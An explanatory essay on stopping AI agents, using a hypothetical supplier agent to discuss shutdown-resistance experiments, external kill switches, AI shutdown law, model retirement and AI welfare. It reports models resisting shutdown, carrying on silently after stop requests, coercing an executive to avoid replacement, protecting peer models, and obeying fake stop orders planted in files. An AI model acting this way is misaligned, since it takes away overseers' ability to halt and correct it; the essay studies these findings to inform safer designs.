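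Thornley and Conitzer present their designs as a failsafe in case other attempts to make an agent safe fail. A company could combine some of these designs, but not all. An agent whose main goal is to stop has a strong preference about how long it runs, so it can't also be neutral about that. The supplier agent could more easily combine neutrality with a habit of asking when it is unsure what the company wants.

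Over several years, the company will probably also replace the model. Equal-length preferences are stored in the parameters during training, so the new model will lack them unless it has had the same training. A transformed goal written into the instructions would carry over, but the new model may follow it less reliably. If the agent keeps its record of past approvals in its notes, the new model will take on the old one's confidence, even though the approvals were for the old model's actions. After every change of model, the company would need to test how the agent responds to a stop order, even if the previous model had accepted such orders for years.

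## Whether running systems can be stopped in practice

After giving the supplier agent a new model, the company can send it a stop order and see whether it obeys. Researchers have run such tests on many leading models, usually by interrupting them mid-task. In the broadest tests, the models obeyed most of the time, but not reliably enough for a company to depend on their cooperation, so the company also needs an external way to cut the agent off and somebody with the authority to use it.

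### A shutdown notice halfway through a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of math problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model saw a notice that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when the instruction gave shutdown priority over all others.

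*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) highlights another result of the study, which ran more than 100,000 trials. Most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. A developer would expect the opposite, because the system prompt contains standing instructions that normally take priority over the user's message.

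*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro that used a stricter test. The model was judged to comply only if its very next action was to run the command that triggered the shutdown. Trying to submit its finished answers first counted as a failure.

| Situation | Runs in which the model complied, out of 1,000 |
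|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown if a notice arrives | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the work is done | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. The team concluded that the models had received two conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which mattered more. Many models also seemed to suspect that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle. In 89% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply despite the simple instruction to allow shutdown, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the notice was part of the real challenge.

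Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The DeepMind team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success, and the DeepMind team also found more failures with Palisade's wording than with its own.

Thorstad adds that the resistance remaining after clear instructions came mostly from one of the 13 models, in a single task where continuing did no harm. But a company can't know in advance which wording will work on its next model.

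### Stop requests during ordinary work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, developed a way to turn almost any recorded work into a shutdown test. Thornley, whose theorems say when an agent will interfere with its button, is one of the authors. The method has three steps:

1. Record an agent working on a task.
2. Cut the recording off at a chosen point.
3. Add a request to stop, show everything up to that point to a model as its own work so far, and record how it responds.

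The researchers tested seven models in three settings. SWE-bench Verified consists of faults to repair in real software projects. Terminal-Bench 2 consists of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. SWE-chat is a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. In each setting, they took 50 tasks or sessions and inserted each of six requests at ten points in each one, for a total of 63,000 tests (7 × 3 × 50 × 6 × 10).

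On average, models failed to comply with requests to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any setting, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. Qwen also kept working after 18.2% of the plainest requests on SWE-chat, which just told it to stop and not to continue the task.

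Even a low rate of failure to stop matters to a company with many agents. If it sends a stop order to 200 agents and each has an independent 1.4% chance of carrying on, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. If each agent's chance is 0.3%, the chance that at least one carries on is still 45%.

An agent may fail to stop without saying so. The harness gave agents explicit ways to postpone or refuse a request, but on the two benchmarks only 17% and 29% of the non-compliant responses used them. Most of the others carried on with the task. On SWE-chat, about 70% postponed or refused. A harness that checks only for refusals would therefore miss many failures, so it should check whether work has stopped.

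On SWE-bench, agents became less likely to stop when told to as the task went on, with non-compliance rising from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%, and on SWE-chat it barely changed. These results track changes over the messages in a recording, so they don't show whether an agent would become less obedient after months in service.

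Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models, acting as judges, estimated how likely each conversation was to be a test. Their estimates averaged about 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks and 0.79 for the SWE-chat tests. Real conversations from a separate collection averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests seemed fairly realistic to these judges, but the scores don't measure what the tested models noticed.

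All the tasks involved software, and the researchers blocked the agents' commands, so a reply of "stop" showed only that the model had agreed to stop. The tests also began when the request to stop arrived, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would have scored as fully compliant.

### Knowing who sent the request

A stop order can be a trick. If a fraudster emails the supplier agent to say that head office has declared an emergency and the agent must stop all work, including its fraud checks, the agent should ignore the email. It should obey the same order when it comes from its operator.

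In the main ShutdownMod tests, the harness identified a trusted operator and let the agent check the request's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so the agent could tell whether the request came from that operator. Checking was optional, and an agent that stopped without checking still counted as compliant. The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without this arrangement, with 300 tests per model on each.

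| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without | Stopped by a fake request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
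| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The percentages show how often models failed to obey genuine requests. Without the signature check, models failed to comply in 502 of 4,200 tests (12%), more than five times the rate with it. The signature alone may not explain the difference, because the runs without it also lacked the description of a trusted operator and a reminder in each request.

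For the last column, the researchers hid a fake order to stop, supposedly from a manager, in files and query results that the agent read. The agent had no way to check the order. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Qwen never did, but it also ignored nearly half of the genuine requests on Terminal-Bench. An agent that can't check a request has to risk either obeying a fake one or ignoring a genuine one. Perez cites a real agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

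Without the check, agents ignored budget warnings most often. The warning stated that the agent had used 95% of its token allowance and must stop immediately. Agents failed to comply in 20.6% of these tests on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 0.9% and 3.1% for an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer. In one test, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Agents may have taken the remaining 5% as permission to finish. A company that wants its agent to stop when its budget runs out should have the harness end the run instead of telling the agent about the budget.

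Some agents checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine and carried on anyway. Such cases made up 61% of the failures on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. They occurred in less than 1% of tests in each setting, but better authentication can't prevent them.

### Why agents carry on

Much of the evidence suggests that AI systems fail to stop because their task is unfinished. In the Google DeepMind experiment, models that had completed their task always complied. In all three ShutdownMod settings, agents were most likely to comply when the message said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. On SWE-chat, they failed to stop in 0.3% of these tests, compared with 2.7% of tests with a plain order to stop. The supplier agent's stop order should probably say that the company no longer wants the work, if that is true.

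The agents' stated reasons only partly fit this explanation. Another model sorted the reasons given in the non-compliant responses. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of these responses cited suspicion of the request, and most of those came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check. In each setting, 12% to 26% of failures were explained by the task taking priority, and another 5% to 14% by the task being nearly finished. On SWE-bench, more than half of the non-compliant responses included no reason. On SWE-chat, 18.5% included agreement to stop but used the action for postponing, which looks more like a clerical mistake than resistance. A stated reason also may not be the cause of the behaviour.

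Unclear instructions can't explain every failure to stop, because "Stop now, please" leaves little room for doubt. They do make unfinished work a bigger obstacle to stopping, since a model that doesn't know whether stopping takes priority over its task may keep working.

The clearest evidence against self-preservation is that Gemini, o3 and o4-mini still complied with shutdown after a warning that a newer model would replace them. But a commenter on the post objected that clear instructions may outweigh a reason to avoid shutdown without removing it. According to instrumental convergence, a model could have such a reason without a survival instinct. One of the researchers replied that the source of the reason matters, because a user can change a task given in the prompt, but a goal learned in training would persist across prompts. The experiment gives little evidence either way about such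 goals.

Self-preservation is a more plausible explanation in other experiments. Anthropic's researchers set up a simulated company in which models learned that an executive was about to replace them. According to Perez, leading models tried to coerce him in 79% to 96% of runs. Most still did so when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would have the same priorities, so unfinished work doesn't fully explain the coercion. The researchers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the scenario.

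Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that all the models they evaluated, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model in some tests without being given that goal. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers suggested the models may be copying how people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* groups this behaviour with earlier findings about models protecting themselves, though the two behaviours may have different causes. If the company appoints a second AI agent to stop the supplier agent when it misbehaves, the company should test whether the second agent actually does so.

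Perez warns that these scenarios are artificial, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs in real use. He contrasts them with a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, in which the misalignment rate was about 16% for resisting shutdown and 26% for saving effort. When a model resists interruption during ordinary work, unfinished work is the best-supported explanation, but it is too early to rule out the others.

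### Cutting the system off from outside

Perez points out that the harness is conventional software. The company can therefore revoke the agent's credentials, close its account or cut its connection regardless of what the model outputs, though each method stops something different.

| What the company cuts off | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The running process | The current run | Automatic restarts, later runs and copies elsewhere |
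| The triggers | New runs | The run in progress |
| The credentials | Access to the database and email | Calls to the model, and access through other credentials |
| The network connection | New contact with other machines | Work on the same machine, and instructions already sent |
| The model provider's account | Calls to that provider's models | The harness, which may switch to another provider |
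| The hardware | Everything on that machine | Copies on other machines |

Ending an agent's process may not stop it for long, because a service that recovers from crashes may treat this as a crash and start the agent again. The company also has to disable the recovery service and any triggers that start the agent. Revoking the agent's credentials cuts off its access even if it restarts, although some access tokens remain valid until they expire. If a token lasts an hour and the agent makes ten edits a minute, it could make up to 600 more edits after its credentials are revoked.

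The more copies of a system are running, the more likely the company is to miss one. If it runs 20 copies of the supplier agent and has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If all the copies use the same credentials, revoking those credentials stops every copy's edits, but the company can't stop one faulty copy without stopping the other 19. To allow both, it could give each copy its own credentials under a single account that it can suspend.

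Agents that work for the supplier agent may have their own credentials. The harness can pass a stop signal down to them, but those tests give little reason to assume that every one will obey, so the company should be able to revoke their access too. The company has less control over other firms' agents. If the supplier agent has asked a bank's agent to make a payment, stopping the supplier agent won't cancel the payment. Perez notes that a clean stop has to deal separately with each scheduled task and each instruction already sent.

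Having several switches helps most when they fail for different reasons. If ending the process fails 5% of the time and revoking the credentials fails 2% of the time, both will fail in 0.1% of emergencies, provided the failures are independent. But if both also require the same administrator's login, and that login is unavailable 1% of the time, the chance that neither works rises to about 1.1%.

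The switch can also break without anyone noticing, for instance when the company moves the agent to a new server. If the chance of this is 1% each month and the company tests the switch once a year, the switch will be broken about 6% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce this to 0.5%. The test should end by checking the database's own log to confirm that the edits have stopped.

Neither the agent nor an intruder should be able to alter the off-switch. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because the malware had accidentally shut the plant down.

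An abrupt stop can itself do harm, so machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and cutting it after a controlled halt. The company could prepare both kinds of stop. For a planned stop, such as one on an expiry date, it would give the agent a few minutes to finish before revoking its credentials and ending the process. If the agent were sending money to fraudsters, the company would revoke the credentials first.

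### Who may use the switch

In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, it stopped within about two minutes. Two cases can't prove that the campaign worked, but the first shows that having a working switch within reach doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it.

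The person with the right to stop the supplier agent may not be able to see the problem. A clerk may notice strange payments but have no access to the credentials, while the administrator who has access knows nothing about invoices. California's safety rules for oil refineries address a similar gap by letting any employee recommend a shutdown because of a hazard and letting the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

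Perez used 1,400 reports from the public AI Incident Database to find out how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. Two language models from different companies coded each report separately, and Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set beforehand. He removed 187 reports in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or about 80%. In the other 241, the stop came from:

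- a company or other private organisation in 76 cases;
- a government agency in 58;
- a court in 41;
- a provider that cut off a service in 34;
- a technical stop while the system was running in 32.

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In another 506, Perez judged that the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them or require their use. In the remaining 126, somebody would first have had to build the technology.

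The pattern reverses for systems that act on their own. Of the 35 such cases in which something was missing, 30 lacked the technology. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the result is weak evidence about agents that edit records. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, before many companies used AI agents.

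Perez's figures cover only reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevented harm is less likely to be reported. They also depend on difficult judgments. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of cases, but agreed on whether a stop had been possible in only 60%. When Perez checked 24 cases on which they had agreed, he corrected five. He coded no incident as impossible to stop, but he counted stops as possible even if they would have needed technology nobody had built.

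He also examined 40 laws, policies and other instruments for governing AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is one of the more specific rules on stopping AI systems. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe halt. A separate article requires organisations using such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it poses certain risks. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order the halt, on what evidence, or under what conditions the system may restart. The supplier agent probably wouldn't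 count as high-risk, so its company would have to settle these questions itself.

The United States has no law specifically for halting a running AI system. In June 2026 the government used export controls instead, ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had restored access worldwide by 1 July, after training a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. Anthropic disputed the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a clear legal process.

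In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

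24 Kanal's *Смертельна кнопка для нейромереж*, citing Politico, reports that the bill would cover companies with technology revenue of at least $500 million a year and models that cost more than $100 million to train. The government could intervene in a "loss of control scenario", which HuffPost Greece's *HΠΑ* describes as a model taking a dangerous action that its developer didn't intend. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* adds that developers would have to report serious failures, and that the response could escalate from limiting a system to shutting it down.

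Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). A developer at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. A developer earning $50 billion a year might be tempted to pay the larger fine rather than comply, since it would be about 15% of one day's revenue.

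Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires instead of competing on safety. People could also dispute how the trigger is defined. Thierer says the system in the Hugging Face incident did what somebody had directed it to do, while the bill's supporters see the incident as a loss of control.

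According to Perez, Congress had not enacted this bill or any other general power to stop AI systems as of early October 2026. He would go further and require several separate points at which someone can stop a system, give public authorities emergency power over the infrastructure it runs on, and guarantee supervisors access to the evidence they need.

An order under the Kill Switch Act would go to a model's developer, not to every company that uses the model. The supplier agent would lose its model without any decision by its owner. But if the agent's harness can switch automatically to another developer's model, the agent will keep editing records.

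## The case for letting a system run indefinitely

A company that can stop its agent may still have good reasons to leave it running. Stopping it can cause harm, destroy useful knowledge or serve someone's bad purposes, and some philosophers think it could be a loss for the AI system itself.

### Services that do harm when they stop

Cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause the accident its operators want to prevent. Suppose two liquids react in a tank and give off heat, while a pump circulates cooling water. Without power, the pump stops but the reaction continues, and the tank may burst. The operators have to shut off the liquids first and keep the cooling on until the reaction dies down.

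A plant's layers of protection are meant to bring it to a safe state, a condition in which it can stay without endangering anyone. In the layers Perez describes, an operator responds to an alarm, and an automatic system closes valves in a set order if a measurement such as temperature crosses a limit. Relief valves and physical barriers deal with whatever the other layers miss. Engineers often design the automatic system so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state.

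A system can be at rest without being safe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

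An AI system that balances a power grid could be in the position of that locomotive, with people relying on it to hold something in place. Switching it off because of a small fault might do more harm than the fault.

Shutdowns can also disrupt more ordinary services, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed. The model had been public for three days when the US government intervened. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take the model down. The formal order came at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work had stopped partway through, and that companies rushed to switch to rival models.

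The effect on customers depended on whether they had a fallback. Everyone who chose Fable 5 in GitLab's agent chat got errors and had to pick another model by hand, according to *Duo* (2026), an incident record from the software-development platform. Notion, which makes office software, moved its customers' custom agents to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026), the incident lasted nearly 19 days, and Notion classed it as minor. Fable 5 would have been harder to replace if customers had built their work around it for three years rather than three days.

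Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide the next day, with cloud platforms to follow. A new filter blocked the reported way around the safeguards in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8. An agent that had worked well on 11 June could therefore behave differently in July, so its owner needed to test it again.

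These cases support fallbacks and orderly stops, but not doing without a switch. Chemical plants have emergency shutdowns because a runaway reaction is worse than a difficult stop. After Lac-Mégantic, regulators wrote rules for securing parked trains. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. It lifted the ban 20 months later, but each aircraft needed specified corrections before flying again.

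For the supplier agent, a safe state might mean that every record contains either the old details or confirmed new ones, payments to unconfirmed accounts are on hold, and a clerk has a list of unanswered emails. The company also has to decide what its fallback is for. Switching to another model keeps the service running if the first becomes unavailable, but it doesn't stop the agent.

### Knowledge that a restart discards

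After three years, the supplier agent may have learned that one supplier always prints its old address on invoices and that another changes banks every January. A new run without that knowledge would repeat mistakes the old one had stopped making.

Stopping a long job can also waste the work already done. According to Axios, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 in early testing to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months. Stopping such a run after 20 hours would lose all 20 hours of work if the harness had saved nothing. With hourly saves, a stop at a random moment would lose 30 minutes of work on average.

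A company can stop an agent and still keep the information it has built up. Using a language model doesn't change its parameters, so the information from a run is in the agent's context, its notes and the files it has edited. The company can store all of these for use in a later run. While the agent is stopped, it can't take actions such as sending a payment, and a person can check the stored notes for mistakes.

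Saving a system's state before a pause has limits. A system that updates its parameters as it works would need to save those too. Customers can't save the parts of a model's reasoning that some providers hide from them. Saving also can't recover opportunities that pass during the pause, such as an early-payment discount that expires. Those losses come from the agent being idle, and a clerk or a second agent can reduce them.

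### Switches in the wrong hands

Anyone who controls an off-switch has power over the people who rely on the system. If one code could stop every copy of a widely used model, anyone who stole it could disrupt thousands of companies at once. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece about the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that the switch would create the danger it is meant to prevent. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the milder worry that an order under the bill could interrupt other companies' business.

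People misuse emergency stops. Perez cites a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled him.

Withdrawing Fable 5 may have been a mistake. The government acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic later tested less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities.

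Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen the report, also told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic hadn't taken the problem seriously enough. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considered the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts murky. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his wider complaint that the government has great power over such models but no coherent rules for when to use it.

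Misuse of an off-switch is a reason to improve the rules about who may use it. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the affair about as stupid as it could have been, but he still thinks the White House needs to be able to demand that a model go offline if it has a good reason.

Railways limit misuse of the alarm by giving passengers and drivers different powers. On current British trains, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, while pulling it between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. The company could likewise let any employee pause the supplier agent for an hour, and require a signed order from a named manager for a longer pause.

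Suppose 50 employees can each pause the agent, and each has a 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake. That averages one mistaken pause every two years. If a pause costs $200, the mistakes cost $100 a year. Suppose also that a serious fraud worth $50,000 happens once in ten years, and that letting all 50 employees pause the agent raises the chance of stopping the fraud in time from 50% to 90%. That saves an average of $2,000 a year, so the wider access is worth having. But if each mistaken pause stopped the agent for weeks and cost $10,000, the mistakes would cost $5,000 a year, and the company should restrict access.

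Restricting a switch can make people in danger feel ignored. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. An employee who pauses the agent should at least get a prompt reply from someone who can do more.

Checking the signature on a stop order shows who sent it but not whether it is wise, and a court may not be able to repair the damage from an unwise one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension, and the government issued a similar one. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An appeal process for AI shutdowns would need to reach decisions within days to be of much use.

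### What a system might lose

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. If an AI system had moral status, how people stopped it would matter morally.

| What people do | What they keep | What the system might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a run | Parameters, context and memory | Time, and any opportunities that pass |
| End a run and discard its context | Parameters, and perhaps notes | The memories and unfinished projects of that run |
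| Retire a model and store it | Parameters | All activity, unless someone runs it again |
| Delete every copy | Nothing that could restart it | Any possible future |

The losses also depend on which entity has the interests. If it is a single run of the model, closing an ordinary chat could matter, and storing the parameters wouldn't help. If it is a character that appears in every copy of the model, deleting one copy would matter very little.

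The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that death is bad because it deprives a person of the good things that more life would have brought. On his view, deleting a system that doesn't degrade would deprive it of far more than a short pause would. Epicurus had argued that death can't harm the person who dies, because that person no longer exists to be harmed. If he was right, even deletion wouldn't harm the system itself, though it could still harm others.

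Whether AI systems have interests at all is a separate dispute. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have enough agency to matter morally, and recommended that companies start preparing. Simon Goldstein, who also works on shutdown-seeking agents, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have argued that some language agents already have wellbeing according to several leading theories of it.

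John Searle disagreed, arguing that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer gets nobody wet. If he was right, the supplier agent loses nothing when it stops, however it describes its situation.

An AI system's moral status wouldn't necessarily be a reason to keep it running, because a system that suffered while it worked could be better off paused. Thomas Metzinger has called for a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial suffering.

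Even with full moral status, people don't have a right to a particular job. A company can dismiss a clerk and take back her keys without ending her life. Likewise, an operator can end the supplier agent's access to the database without deleting its parameters, and the case against deletion is much stronger than the case against ending access. A right to continue would also be hard to honor if every running copy had one, because someone with enough computers could create a million new claims overnight.

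The best response to this uncertainty is probably to preserve what might matter when doing so is cheap, while retaining the power to stop the system. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a two-terabyte model costs about $40 a month. Keeping it available to the public costs far more because it occupies expensive chips.

### Retired models and the people who miss them

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, follows roughly this approach. Anthropic promises to preserve the parameters of its public models and of any others it uses heavily for its own work. Before retiring a model, the company interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses about future models, but doesn't promise to act on them.

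Anthropic gave four reasons for taking the retirement of AI models seriously: some users value a particular model, researchers can still learn from old ones, models might have welfare, and retiring them can pose a safety risk. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical methods, but sometimes misbehaved when it had no other option.

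Preserving the parameters might make retirement less threatening to a model, but this depends on what the model's behaviour aims at. An agent that acts as though it values only accurate supplier records gains nothing from archived parameters alone. If it were certain that someone would restart it after 1,000 steps, and its discount factor were 0.999, storage would preserve about 37% of the value of continuing. If it thought the chance of a restart was only one in ten, storage would preserve less than 4%.

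Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers in a trial interview were mostly neutral about its retirement and included a request for more support for users who would miss it. Anthropic later kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it, and gave it a newsletter because it had expressed interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic acknowledges that such interviews are an imperfect guide because the context can bias a model's answers.

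Häggström's *On model weight preservation* notes that Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's commitments to preserve model weights but wanted the company to do more. In response to demands for access to old models, Anthropic says the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* doubts this, because running an old model once a month should need very little computing, but concedes that keeping its software working could add to the cost.

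The best-known objections to a retirement came from users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Some users had built creative projects or daily routines around GPT-4o, and some described its removal as the loss of a friend. They found the new model colder and complained that they had no warning. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT again, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is still several hundred thousand people because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

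Their loss was real whether or not GPT-4o had any interests. It is a good reason to give users longer notice and help moving to another model, and perhaps continued access. But a popular model can still be unsafe. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and several families have sued the company, claiming that the model contributed to a relative's suicide. A developer that could never withdraw a popular model couldn't act on such evidence.

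### Outlasting purpose, owner and consent

An agent can do its job perfectly after the job has stopped being useful. If the company starts buying everything through one wholesaler, the supplier agent may keep updating 4,000 addresses that nobody will use again. It hasn't made a mistake, so a test of its accuracy won't reveal the problem.

An agent that runs indefinitely may outlast its owner. If the company that owns it goes bankrupt, the agent could keep writing to suppliers until someone closes its account. Perez cites Zittrain's worry that agents without clear rules about who may turn them off could end up like space junk. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models has a similar gap, since it guarantees storage only for as long as the company exists.

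Public consent can also lapse. Suppose a city votes in 2026 for an AI system that watches its streets through cameras. By 2056, many of the voters will have died or moved away, and most residents will never have had a say. They might still approve of the system, but 30 years of faultless operation doesn't show that they do. Renewal lets them decide, as long as they can realistically refuse.

Halting an AI system may not quickly restore a service that people depend on. Perez imagines a system that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Even after the system is halted, the plants take days to recover. Israel experienced a similar loss of supply in September 2026, when a bloom of bacteria shut down most of its desalination capacity.

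People also need more evidence to justify stopping a system as they come to depend on it. Suppose the company suspects that the supplier agent has a fault that will cost $50,000 if the agent keeps running. In the first year, the clerks still remember how to do the work, and stopping the agent costs $2,000, so the company should stop it if the chance of a fault is above 4%. Five years later, the clerks have left and stopping costs $40,000, so the company should stop the agent only if the chance is above 80%. If stopping costs $60,000, it is cheaper to leave the agent running even when the fault is certain.

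The company can limit this by having clerks handle the suppliers without the agent for one day every three months, so that they keep their skills and find out which instructions are missing. At $500 a day, that costs $2,000 a year. Unlike a test of the switch alone, the exercise shows whether the company can cope once the agent is off.

### Must control eventually fail?

*Designing for perpetual control*, a forum essay, makes a more general argument against running an AI system forever. It compares perpetual safety to a perpetual motion machine, a comparison it takes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The argument goes roughly like this:

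1. A fully autonomous learning machine keeps changing in response to the world.
2. Of all the ways it could change and still keep running, only a tiny fraction are safe.
3. Built-in controls can't correct every dangerous change, because the machine and its surroundings interact in ways too complex to track.
4. Given enough time, the machine will therefore change in a way that causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction.

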